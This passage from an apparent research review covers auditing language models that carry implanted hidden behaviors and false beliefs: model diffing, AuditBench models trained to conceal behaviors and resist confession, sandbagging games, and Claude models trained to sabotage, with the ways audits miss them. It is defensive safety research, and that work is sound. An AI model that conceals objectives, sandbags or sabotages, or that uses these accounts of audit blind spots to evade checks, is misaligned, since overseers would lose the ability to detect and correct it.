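Mixing also added false leads. In many of the mixed models, Diff Mining turned up pornographic words, probably because chat training had suppressed them and the web pages brought them back. This is a small-scale version of the search problem from the theory section, where the auditor has to find the implanted content among other changes that are just as real.

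Repeated patterns in the synthetic documents can have the same effect. Kocher and colleagues examined a model that had learned false facts about cakes and code comments. They grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings.

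### A result at 70 billion parameters

Diff Mining takes little enough compute to run on large models, and Kocher and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted biases. Other researchers had trained this model to act on false claims about which answers reward models score highly. A reward model scores an assistant's answers during training, so the assistant might learn to aim for high scores. One of the claims was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. The model had also received further training to hide the biases.

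Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases among those that rose most often. "Kotlin", a programming language, was on 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" was on 12.5%. The most common token was "AI", which fits the theme all the biases share. Which tokens rose also depended on the text used. Text in several languages raised names of colors, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and math problems raised "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities.

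This shows that traces of implanted content can remain readable in a model with 70 billion parameters, even after training meant to hide the content. It contradicts the expectation that dilution would erase the traces by that size. But no smaller model had the same 52 biases, so the result doesn't show whether the traces are weaker than they would be at 8 billion parameters.

The third also overstates what an auditor would learn, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against the list of known biases, which a real auditor would not have. Common words such as "for" and "with" also appeared on 7 to 8% of the lists. "Kotlin" stands out from these, but "population", which matches a bias about countries, was on 7.7%, the same as "for". Without the list of biases, an auditor would have little reason to pick out "population". An auditor who noticed "Kotlin" would still have to discover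 that the model avoids a particular kind of code in that language.

Diff Mining also found a clear trace of much broader training in a model of the same size. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay".

### Looking for features that only one model has

A crosscoder works like a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has one vector for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model's vector is much longer, fine-tuning probably created or strengthened the feature.

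Ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrowly fine-tuned models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) attribute this in *Delta-Crosscoder* to crosscoders being trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible with a limited number of features at a time. Features that both models use all the time help reconstruction far more than a small, rare change does, so they take up the available places. This dilution happens in the auditor's tool rather than in the model itself, and it could get worse with size if larger models have more common features to reconstruct.

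Their solution is to set aside 80% of the features for differences between the models and to add a training objective that rewards predicting those differences. They then examine only the three features whose vectors grew most in the fine-tuned model. In a model with a false belief about a vote on abortion in Kansas, one of these features responded most strongly to words like "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". Across ten model organisms, the method did better than others based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as ADL.

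The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters. A Delta-Crosscoder usually has five times as many features as the model's width, so the number would rise from about 20,000 at width 4,096 to about 41,000 at width 8,192. An auditor who reads only the top three features has no extra work, provided the implanted content is still among them. The method does need more compute as models grow, because each comparison requires training a new crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, while ADL and Diff Mining only run the two models on existing text.

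Auditors can also compare weights. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between two weight matrices into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. The auditor can then keep only the largest few pieces and check whether the implanted behavior survives. A rank-64 adapter produces at most 64 pieces per matrix, however wide the model is, although wider models usually have more layers and therefore more matrices. After full fine-tuning, the number of pieces per matrix can be as large as the model's width.

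### The same secret words at four sizes

The broadest comparison of model sizes comes from Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who studied 20 secret words in four models. They gave a natural language autoencoder the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations and checked whether its description named the secret word.

The table gives their measure of activation shift, explained in the theory section, as the median over the 20 words at each size.

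| Model | Shift on neutral prompts | Shift on prompts that ask for the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.097 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.101 | 0.516 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.177 | 0.720 |

The shift did not shrink as models grew, and it was largest in the 70-billion-parameter model on both kinds of prompt. The fairest comparison is between the two Gemma models, which are 3,840 and 5,376 dimensions wide. If fine-tuning moved activations by a fixed distance, this measure, which squares distances, should have been almost 30% lower in the larger model. Instead, it was about level on neutral prompts and nearly twice as high on prompts about the secret word. This contradicts the simplest form of the dilution expectation, though a higher learning rate or firmer learning in the larger models could have offset a real effect of width.

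These measurements also help explain why the tool reconstructed activations less accurately in the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter models than in the original. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations further, and the tool for that model also lost more accuracy than the other tools did for a shift of the same size.

A larger shift did not make the secret word easier to recover. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 20 neutral requests that never mention the word and sampled four descriptions of each difference. At the best position in the prompt, the tool named the secret word more often for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma than for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, as expected if larger models have cleaner representations. But it also did better on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen than on the smaller Gemma, and better on the larger Gemma than on the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

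The best positions came before the user's request, in the fixed text that sets up the conversation. Activations there are identical whatever the user asks, so the 20 requests amount to a single measurement for each secret word, and the tool tends to succeed on all of them or none. With 20 words per model, a few lucky or unlucky results can change the ranking. The tool also often mentioned "book" and "song" for models that were hiding other words, so its successes with those two words are weak evidence.

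Where a model keeps information may also vary with size. In a separate test, the researchers combined activations from the original models, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When they read the activation at the word itself, 80 to 87% of the tool's descriptions named the right answer for all four models. When they read it at the last token of the prompt, 87% still did for the 70-billion-parameter model, but few did for the others. As with Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, reading the same position in every model could distort a comparison of sizes.

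The quality of the tool matters at least as much. On three models with harmful advice, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, agents that used the tool's descriptions averaged a grade of 2.67, compared with 3.55 for ADL and 1.80 for a black-box agent. The tool had learned to describe single activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained it further on differences between activations. For secret words outside this training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. They did not retrain the tools for the two larger models because of the cost.

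## Audits of large models with known hidden behaviors

Model diffing gives an auditor clues, but the auditor still has to decide which ones to follow, question the model and name the hidden behavior. AuditBench tests that whole process on models with 70 billion parameters. Its published audits all use this one size, so they can't show a trend with size, but they do show how much audit results can vary at a fixed size.

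### How AuditBench hides its behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with certain subjects or users. One model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

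The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways. In the SDF versions, the model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. In the transcript distillation versions, it trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Both methods used a rank-64 adapter.

Many of these models readily described their hidden behavior when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a language model playing PRISM-4 had confessed under pressure, and had another model rewrite the replies to remove the confession. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also used the original confessions as examples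 of what not to say and suppressed confessions more. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and it usually gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them identifies the hidden behavior. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

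### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the agent can do with it | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Send messages and set system prompts | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Have the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Have the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Choose the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
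| Petri summaries | Read summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal replies with replies steered toward honesty | 22.3% |

A scaffolded tool has a second language model write 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results to the agent. Without scaffolding, text completion, user sampling and prefilling scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

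Most of the benefit came from the SDF models. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on SDF models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. These models had learned from documents, so a request to continue raw text resembles their training. The gains on transcript-trained models were modest and mostly disappeared with KTO.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Among models with SFT, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for SDF models and changed it by about one percentage point for transcript-trained models. Among models with KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 points for SDF models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained models.

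On some models, the agent found the hidden behavior largely because of a single tool. One SDF model expresses skepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turned up features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the agent has the model write the user's messages, exposed the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. That model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. This detail comes from the content of the training conversations, much as culinary words on unrelated text come from the cake documents.

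None of the five white-box tools compares a model with its original, so these results provide little evidence about how well ADL or Diff Mining would do. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* later applied two comparison methods to AuditBench. One of them, which uses singular value decomposition to reduce the rank of the weight change, did substantially better than earlier methods on SDF models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones.

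### The same size, very different success

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of its runs on SDF models with SFT and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. These models all have 70 billion parameters and the same 14 behaviors, so the training method alone more than halved the success rate.

A comparison across sizes has to hold the training method fixed. If one research group audited small models made in the first way and another audited large models made in the second, their combined results would show success falling steeply with size, and readmight attribute the fall to dilution even if size had no effect. The earlier comparison of Qwen3 1.7B and 32B with ADL did hold the method fixed, but it used SDF without any training against confession. Such models are probably easy to audit at either size, which may be why the agent identified nearly every subject.

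The choice of behavior matters about as much. With chat alone, the agent identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across all four versions of the model, but identified the model that defers to users even when they are wrong in only 17 of 64.

Mistakes in training can also make a model look unusual. In the first version of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models sometimes finished a reply and then went on to write the user's next message. In a targeted test of the worst model, this happened in 66.3% of responses. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate fell to 0.6%. They also reran all their experiments, so figures from earlier versions of the benchmark may differ from those given here. If a fault like this affected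 only one of two model sizes, an auditor might find that model stranger for reasons unrelated to the implanted behavior.

### When the agent has the evidence and misses the behavior

A tool can bring up good evidence without making the agent any more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used the tool. On the SDF behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably brought up, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. With plain prefilling, the agent tended to choose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

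Other tools distracted the agent. Petri is an automated auditor that runs many test conversations, and its default scenarios are mostly about high-stakes sabotage. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up on Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models falsely admit to misbehavior, and the agent then investigated those admissions. On SDF models with SFT, Petri lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

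An agent may read the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model writes code that passes impossible tests by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

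This gap could distort a comparison of model sizes. An audit's success rate is roughly the chance that the tool brings up the evidence, multiplied by the chance that the agent then recognizes it. Suppose a tool brings up the evidence in 60% of small models and 80% of large ones. If the large models' outputs also contain more distractions, the agent might recognize the evidence half the time in small models but only 35% of the time in large ones. Success would then be 30% for small models and 28% for large ones, so the success rates would not show the real improvement in readability.

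An audit can just as easily seem to support cleaner representations when the tool reads small and large models equally well. Suppose the tool brings up the evidence in 60% of models at both sizes, but large models answer follow-up questions more clearly. If the agent recognizes the evidence, when it does come up, 30% of the time in small models and 50% in large ones, success rises from 18% to 30%.

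Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without running an investigation. In one test, a language model read a fixed batch of a tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. In the other, a grader who knew the behavior judged whether each output pointed toward it. The second test is easier because the grader only has to check evidence against a known answer, not come up with one. It also comes closer to measuring what can be read from a model, whereas the agent's success rate also depends on the agent. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might close part of the gap.

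### Comparing 14 and 70 billion parameters

Sheshadri and colleagues also implanted the behaviors in Qwen3 14B, using the same methods and data. They report how strongly these models show the behaviors and how often the models confess, but they report no audits of them. Anthropic's summary of the benchmark gives the model as Qwen3 32B, while the paper and the later studies that use these models give 14B. A few later studies have used the 14B models, and two of them also used the 70B models.

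Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, came closest to auditing both sets. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to have a known behavior, and trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behavior. An auditor can attach the adapter to another model fine-tuned from the same original and ask that model whether it does anything unusual.

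On the AuditBench versions of Qwen3 14B, the share of answers that described the hidden behavior rose from 1.9% to 10.0% as the number of behavior categories used to train the adapter increased from one to five, and then leveled off. On Llama 3.3 70B, adapters trained on seven categories averaged 25.6% when those categories included harmless role-play and 40.5% when they did not. Qwen's seven-category adapter was also trained on harmless role-play, so it is fairer to compare its rate of about 10% with Llama's 25.6%.

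These figures favor the larger model, but they come from separate experiments on two model families, and Shenoy and colleagues did not present them as a test of size. The larger models may also have had stronger behaviors to report. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used SDF to retrain four of the AuditBench behaviors into both original models and scored how strongly each appeared, from 0 to 100. Qwen3 14B averaged 60.9 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 74.6, compared with 24.5 and 27.2 for the unmodified models. The scores varied widely between behaviors, but a gap of this kind could make the 70B models easier to audit even if both models represent what they learned in the same way.

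Shenoy and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3 model, using the same categories of behavior at each size. With the adapter, models described behaviors that the adapter had not been trained on in 37.7% of answers at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

These two results match the distinction between separability and conspicuousness. The adapter, like a linear probe, learns from labeled examples, and auditing with it uncovered more in larger models, while asking the models about themselves without it worked no better as they grew. Even a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of Qwen3 14B did about 69% as well as the full one, which suggests that the information was already in an accessible form. But larger models may also be better at learning to give this sort of description, or may have learned the behaviors more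 firmly. The adapters also produce many false reports, which describe behaviors from the adapter's training that the audited model does not have.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* audited only the 14B set. Its method trains the suspect model and the original on 200 examples of a behavior related to the suspected one, updating only a random fraction of the adapter's weights. A model that already has the hidden behavior should learn the related one more readily. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models that had passed the study's screening from the original, most clearly when 10 to 20% of the weights could change. When all of them could change, both models learned the behavior and the difference shrank. The auditor needs a fairly good idea of what to look for, so this too is closer to a test of separability.

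### A side effect that barely changes with size

SDF had made Qwen3 8B more likely to believe that invented things were real. Nutter and colleagues call this effect reality drift, and they also measured it at both sizes. They asked each model whether various things were real or fictional, then subtracted the average probability of "real" for made-up things from the average for real ones.

| Measure, in percentage points | Qwen3 14B, original | Qwen3 14B, after SDF | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, after SDF |
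|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 78.0 | 22.6 |
| Gap between real things and well-known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 86.5 | 50.3 |

For made-up things, the gap shrank by 56 points in the smaller model and 55 in the larger one. For famous fiction, it shrank somewhat less in the larger model, perhaps because that model was trained on more text about Harry Potter. The researchers also applied linear truth probes to statements that these things exist. The probes lost similar amounts of separation in the two models, about 20 points in the smaller and 18 in the larger.

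If implanted content left a fainter trace in a larger model because it made up a smaller share of the model, the drift should have been milder at 70 billion parameters. The comparison is one of the better tests available because it uses the same four behaviors and training method at both sizes. But it involves two model families, and the behaviors were stronger in the larger model. Nutter and colleagues note that stronger behavior often comes with more damage of this kind, so the difference in strength could hide some dilution. They also took these measurements before training the models to conceal anything.

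The drift depends heavily on how the model is trained. Putting a fixed tag in front of every document, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed most of the drift in Qwen3 14B but also weakened the behaviors. An auditor who relied on drift would probably miss a cake model trained with the tag, whatever its size.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden behavior and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). Their model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams investigated it, and three found the hidden objective.

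Anthropic later released a replica of the model built on Llama 3.3 70B. Diff Mining found traces of at least a third of this replica's 52 biases. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter and asked the replica 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned the goal that connects the biases, which is to please reward models. The same kind of content exists in both models, but Anthropic has not published the size of the first, and no published study seems to have run the same audit on both.

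In another game, at 70 billion parameters, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to do deliberately badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging, while another team tried to catch them. None of the ten detection methods did so reliably. The introspection adapter later gave a partial signal on two of these models. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, against 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag, but it usually described the wrong subject or trigger.

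### Models of undisclosed size

Anthropic has also examined some of its own Claude models after implanting misbehavior in them. These models may well have more than 70 billion parameters, but Anthropic does not publish the counts, so nobody outside the company can plot the models on a graph of success against size.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words, to the original model from the 2025 game. To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final activations, at that point and later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even when the prompt was a simple multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in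 a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers used the ordinary logit lens on the model with the objective.

The study also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the lens's top ten. The cheating model showed many of these words, most clearly when its reply had to begin with "I", while a comparison model showed almost none. The words were already common after training on synthetic documents, before the model had practiced any cheating. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens found nothing.

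These results show that implanted misbehavior can be readable in a commercial model, but they are not audits, because the researchers knew what each model had learned and chose which words to count. An auditor with no hypothesis might have overlooked "reward" and "bias" in the model from the 2025 game, since they appeared alongside unremarkable words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind audit. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the saboteurs to evade an audit. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who works on Anthropic's pre-release audits then had two hours to review the results.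 The researcher identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

Petri's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report. The saboteurs' average scores did not stand out because the harmless versions also misbehaved erratically. The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The tool-to-agent gap here lay between two stages of one automated system. The outcome also depended partly on how well behaved the comparison models were, since the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs against the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

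Catching three out of three saboteurs is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 29% to 100%. The result is also consistent with the dilution expectation, which predicts only that audits succeed less often on larger models. Treutlein and colleagues audited a single model size, so finding a trend would require running the same audit on a smaller model with the same sabotage training. Comparing their result with AuditBench's 22.2% would be misleading because the AuditBench models had learned to hide their behavior and were audited by an agent working alone.

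DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, is the largest model of known size in this group. Nutter and colleagues used SDF to implant AuditBench's animal welfare behavior in it. The behavior took hold, and the model again became more willing to treat made-up things as real. They trained it only once, with a single behavior, and did not have it audited. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. An adapter's share of all the parameters is therefore smaller than its share of those used for a given token, and the dilution expectation leaves open which share should matter.

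## Experiments that could decide between the two expectations

The closest published test implanted the same five false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B, but the audit was too easy at both sizes to show in which model they were harder to find. A laboratory could learn much more using open models and existing methods, but it would need to test more model sizes and more facts, use a harder audit, and rule out other reasons why small and large models might differ.

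### What distorts a comparison between sizes

Many published comparisons mix model families. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to recognize a model's made-up answers from its activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes worked clearly better at the start of an answer than four tokens later, but in Pythia-6.9B the position made almost no difference. Since two models of nearly the same size can differ this much, researchers should compare sizes within one family. They should also use only dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, and not mixture-of-experts models.

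A rank-64 adapter makes up a smaller share of the weights in a wider model, and the dilution expectation may depend on that share. To test this, researchers can train one set of models with rank-64 adapters and another with the rank set to 1/64 of the model's width, which is 16 at width 1,024 and 80 at width 5,120. In the second set, the adapter is always about 3% of the size of a square weight matrix. If the facts get harder to find as models get wider in the first set but not in the second, the adapter's shrinking share of the weights is probably the cause.

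Changing the rank can also change the best learning rate. In the usual LoRA setup, Chen and colleagues found that quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate, unless the adapter's output is divided by its rank. With that division, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

The learning rate still has to suit each model size. Researchers could start from Thinking Machines' estimate for a given width, try several rates around it, and keep the one that makes the model best at predicting unseen cake documents. They should choose the rate before any audit, so nobody can pick the one that gives the more interesting result. The rates tried should be close together, because Chen and colleagues found that with the division by rank, a rate slightly above the best one could make training diverge.

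Larger models also learn more from the same text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. The share of text the models had memorized rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The same cake documents may well leave a firmer belief in a larger model, so researchers have to compare models when they hold the belief equally firmly, as well as after equal training.

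Scores near the top or bottom of a scale hide differences. In *Detection Without Correction*, probes on Pythia-160M had an AUROC of 0.481 at the start of the answer, close to the 0.5 that guessing gives. A graph of scores against model size that began with this model might rise steeply only because the probes need a model of some minimum size to work at all. To avoid both extremes, researchers can adjust the audit on a middle-sized model until it succeeds about half the time, then use it unchanged on the other models.

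An audit can also work better at the model size it was developed on. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of their 70-billion-parameter models and read activations at layers 40 and 50 of 80. Qwen3 1.7B has only 28 layers, so those layer numbers can't be reused there. A fair comparison would tune the tools with equal effort at every size, using facts left out of the main experiment, and choose layers by relative depth.

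Finally, a linear probe can fit more labelings by chance in a wider model. Projecting all activations to the same number of dimensions removes that advantage, but a random projection biases the comparison against the wider model. Suppose two groups of activations are a distance s apart and have standard deviation σ in every direction. A random projection from d dimensions to k shrinks the distance to about s√(k/d) but leaves the standard deviation in each remaining direction at σ. With k = 512, the ratio of distance to standard deviation falls to 71% of its original value at width 1,024 and to 32% at width 5,120.

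It is probably better to apply principal component analysis to the probe's training statements and keep the 100 directions of greatest variation in every model. With 400 training statements, a probe in 100 dimensions will almost never fit random labels perfectly. This could still discard a weak direction that matters, so researchers should try random projections too. If separability rises with size even under a random projection, that is good evidence that the improvement is real.

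### The main experiment

Alibaba's Qwen3 family has six dense models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two largest are both 5,120 dimensions wide but have 40 and 64 layers, while the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters both have 36 layers but differ in width. Comparing these pairs could show whether a trend depends on width, as most of the theory assumes, or on total size. However, Alibaba trained only the five smaller chat models to imitate larger ones, so researchers should check any result on another model family.

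The experiment could use 60 false facts, 15 from each of the four plausibility classes that Slocum and colleagues defined. Generating documents for one fact cost them about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, so 60 facts would cost about $4,800 or $960. The same documents can be used for every model size. Because plausibility depends on what a model has already learned, researchers should also measure each fact's plausibility on each unmodified model.

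Each model trains on the 40,000 documents for one fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages in one version and 80,000 in another. These mixtures are more realistic than training on the documents alone, but they could make the audit too hard, since added web text leaves little for ADL to detect. The tools should include Diff Mining, which worked better on mixed data. A few models trained without web pages would confirm that the tools work at every model size.

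The experiment needs 720 adapters, one for each combination of 60 facts, six model sizes and two mixtures. Repeating the training for 12 facts with two more random seeds, at all six sizes and one mixture, adds 144 adapters and shows how much the results vary with the seed.

The experiment also needs control models that contain no false fact, because a search method can give the same result when nothing has been implanted. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoors into a model with 4 billion parameters and, for each backdoor, trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. One of their methods looked for the trigger by checking which tokens the changed weights respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but ranked it just as high in the matching controls. The method detected tokens the model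 had learned to respond to, whether or not they affected its behavior.

The cake experiment could include two sets of 20 control adapters at each model size, one trained on web pages alone and the other on synthetic documents that give the correct facts, such as 350°F for cakes. These 240 controls would bring the total to 1,104 adapters. An auditor who reports "something about baking" equally often for the true and false cake documents has detected the subject but not the false belief. A laboratory with less computing power could use four sizes and one mixture, which would take 240 adapters for the false facts.

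### Equal training or equal belief

Researchers should compare model sizes in two ways. The first is to train every model on the same documents for the same number of steps, which shows what to expect if somebody trains the same false fact into a larger system. Larger models may end up believing the facts more firmly after this training, so the second is to adjust the models until all sizes believe each fact equally firmly. This shows whether size itself makes a fact harder or easier to find.

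Suppose that after equal training, auditors find 60% of the implanted facts in both the smallest and the largest model, but the largest model's belief in them is firmer. If auditors find only 45% in the largest model when its belief is as firm as the smallest model's, then firmer belief had offset an effect of dilution in the first comparison. An auditor who only wants to know how a method will perform on a larger system could still rely on the 60%.

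Percentages are a poor way to match models' belief near 100%, because probabilities of 98% and 99.9% for the false answer look similar but correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 999 to 1. Researchers could match the odds on multiple-choice questions, then check that the models also agree on less direct tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

One way to equalize belief is to stop training the larger models earlier, but they then see fewer documents, which by itself makes a model less likely to bring up the subject. Another is to finish the training and then weaken the adapter, so that the weights become W + cBA, where c is between 0 and 1. All the models then see the same documents, but weakening the adapter may reduce belief and the traces of training at different rates. A trend that appears with both methods would be more convincing than one that appears with only one.

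### What to measure

Testing separability requires labels that show whether a claim was implanted, not just what it is about. The tester could collect claims from the cake documents, such as 450°F, frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla, and pair them with equally false claims that the documents do not contain, such as 550°F. The tester would then train a probe on some pairs and test whether it can identify the implanted claims in the rest. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe trained the same way on the original model removes the part that comes from wording alone. The tester should also train a general probe for falsehood on the other facts and apply it to the cake claims.

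Researchers measure the activation shift by dividing the length of the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations by the typical length of an activation. They should measure it separately on baking text and on unrelated text, because a fact that the model uses only where it is relevant may cause a large shift on recipes and almost none on football reports.

The rank of telling words measures what a blind readout contains, independently of the auditor's skill. Before training, researchers list words that would reveal each fact. The tools then rank tokens, and the score is the best rank of any listed word. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several diffing methods this way, and the best one ranked a telling word among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because a real auditor has no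 such list.

Two details could distort this score. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, so no single token can represent 450°F, and the lists will show the subject more readily than the claim. Larger models also have more layers, which gives a word more chances to rank high by luck. If each layer ranked 150,000 tokens at random, a given word's best rank would typically be about 5,200 over 28 layers and 2,300 over 64. Reading the same number of layers in every model removes that advantage.

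A study of size should also include both the method that compares weights and at least one of ADL and Diff Mining, since a trend in only one kind of method might reflect a weakness of that method. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models to behave like the original on ordinary prompts. This pushed revealing words far down the lists from ADL and Diff Mining but had little effect on the weight comparison. Rearranging a model's hidden units, which leaves its behavior unchanged, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two.

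For the blind audit, an investigator agent receives the models and controls in random order, with the same limits on prompts and tokens at every size. It names one implanted fact or reports that there is none, and gives a probability for its answer. Sheshadri and colleagues allowed ten guesses, which suits a comparison of tools but makes lucky correct answers more likely. Graders should score the subject and the specific claim separately. The agent should also audit each model once with chat alone and once with the diffing tools, so that researchers can tell whether size affects what the model reveals in chat or what the tools detect.

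The experiments also need to measure false alarms on control models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tried ten standard ways of provoking hidden behavior, such as choosing the opening words of a reply or casting the model as a different character, on five model organisms and five controls. The behaviors appeared about as often in the controls as in the organisms. An auditor who tested only the organisms might have counted many of their replies as discoveries. If larger models produce more false alarms, researchers should compare success across model sizes at the same false-alarm rate.

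### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each explanation predicts each measure should change as models grow, with belief held equal. It includes the possibility that plausible implanted facts blend in because the model represents them like its genuine knowledge. Some entries are inferences from the arguments behind the explanations, because nobody has stated the explanations precisely enough to settle every entry.

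| Measure | Dilution | Cleaner representations | Blending in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe trained on the implanted claims | Falls or stays level | Rises | Stays level or rises |
| Accuracy of a falsehood probe trained on other facts | Falls | Rises | Falls for plausible facts, may rise for egregious ones |
| Relative activation shift on baking text | Falls | Stays level or rises | Stays level |
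| Relative activation shift on unrelated text | Falls | No clear prediction | Falls |
| Rank of telling words on unrelated text | Gets worse | Gets better | Gets worse for plausible facts |
| Blind audit success | Falls | Rises | Falls for plausible facts |
| False alarms on controls | Rise | Stay level or fall | Stay level |

Audit success alone cannot distinguish dilution from blending in, because both can lower it. Comparing the shift on baking text with the shift on unrelated text can help. If the shift on baking text keeps its relative size while the other disappears, the larger model has confined the fact to baking. If both shrink together, the fact has become a smaller part of the model's activity everywhere. Results for egregious facts also help, since dilution should affect them as much as plausible ones.

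The results could also support both expectations if the labeled probe became more accurate in larger models while the blind audit became less successful.

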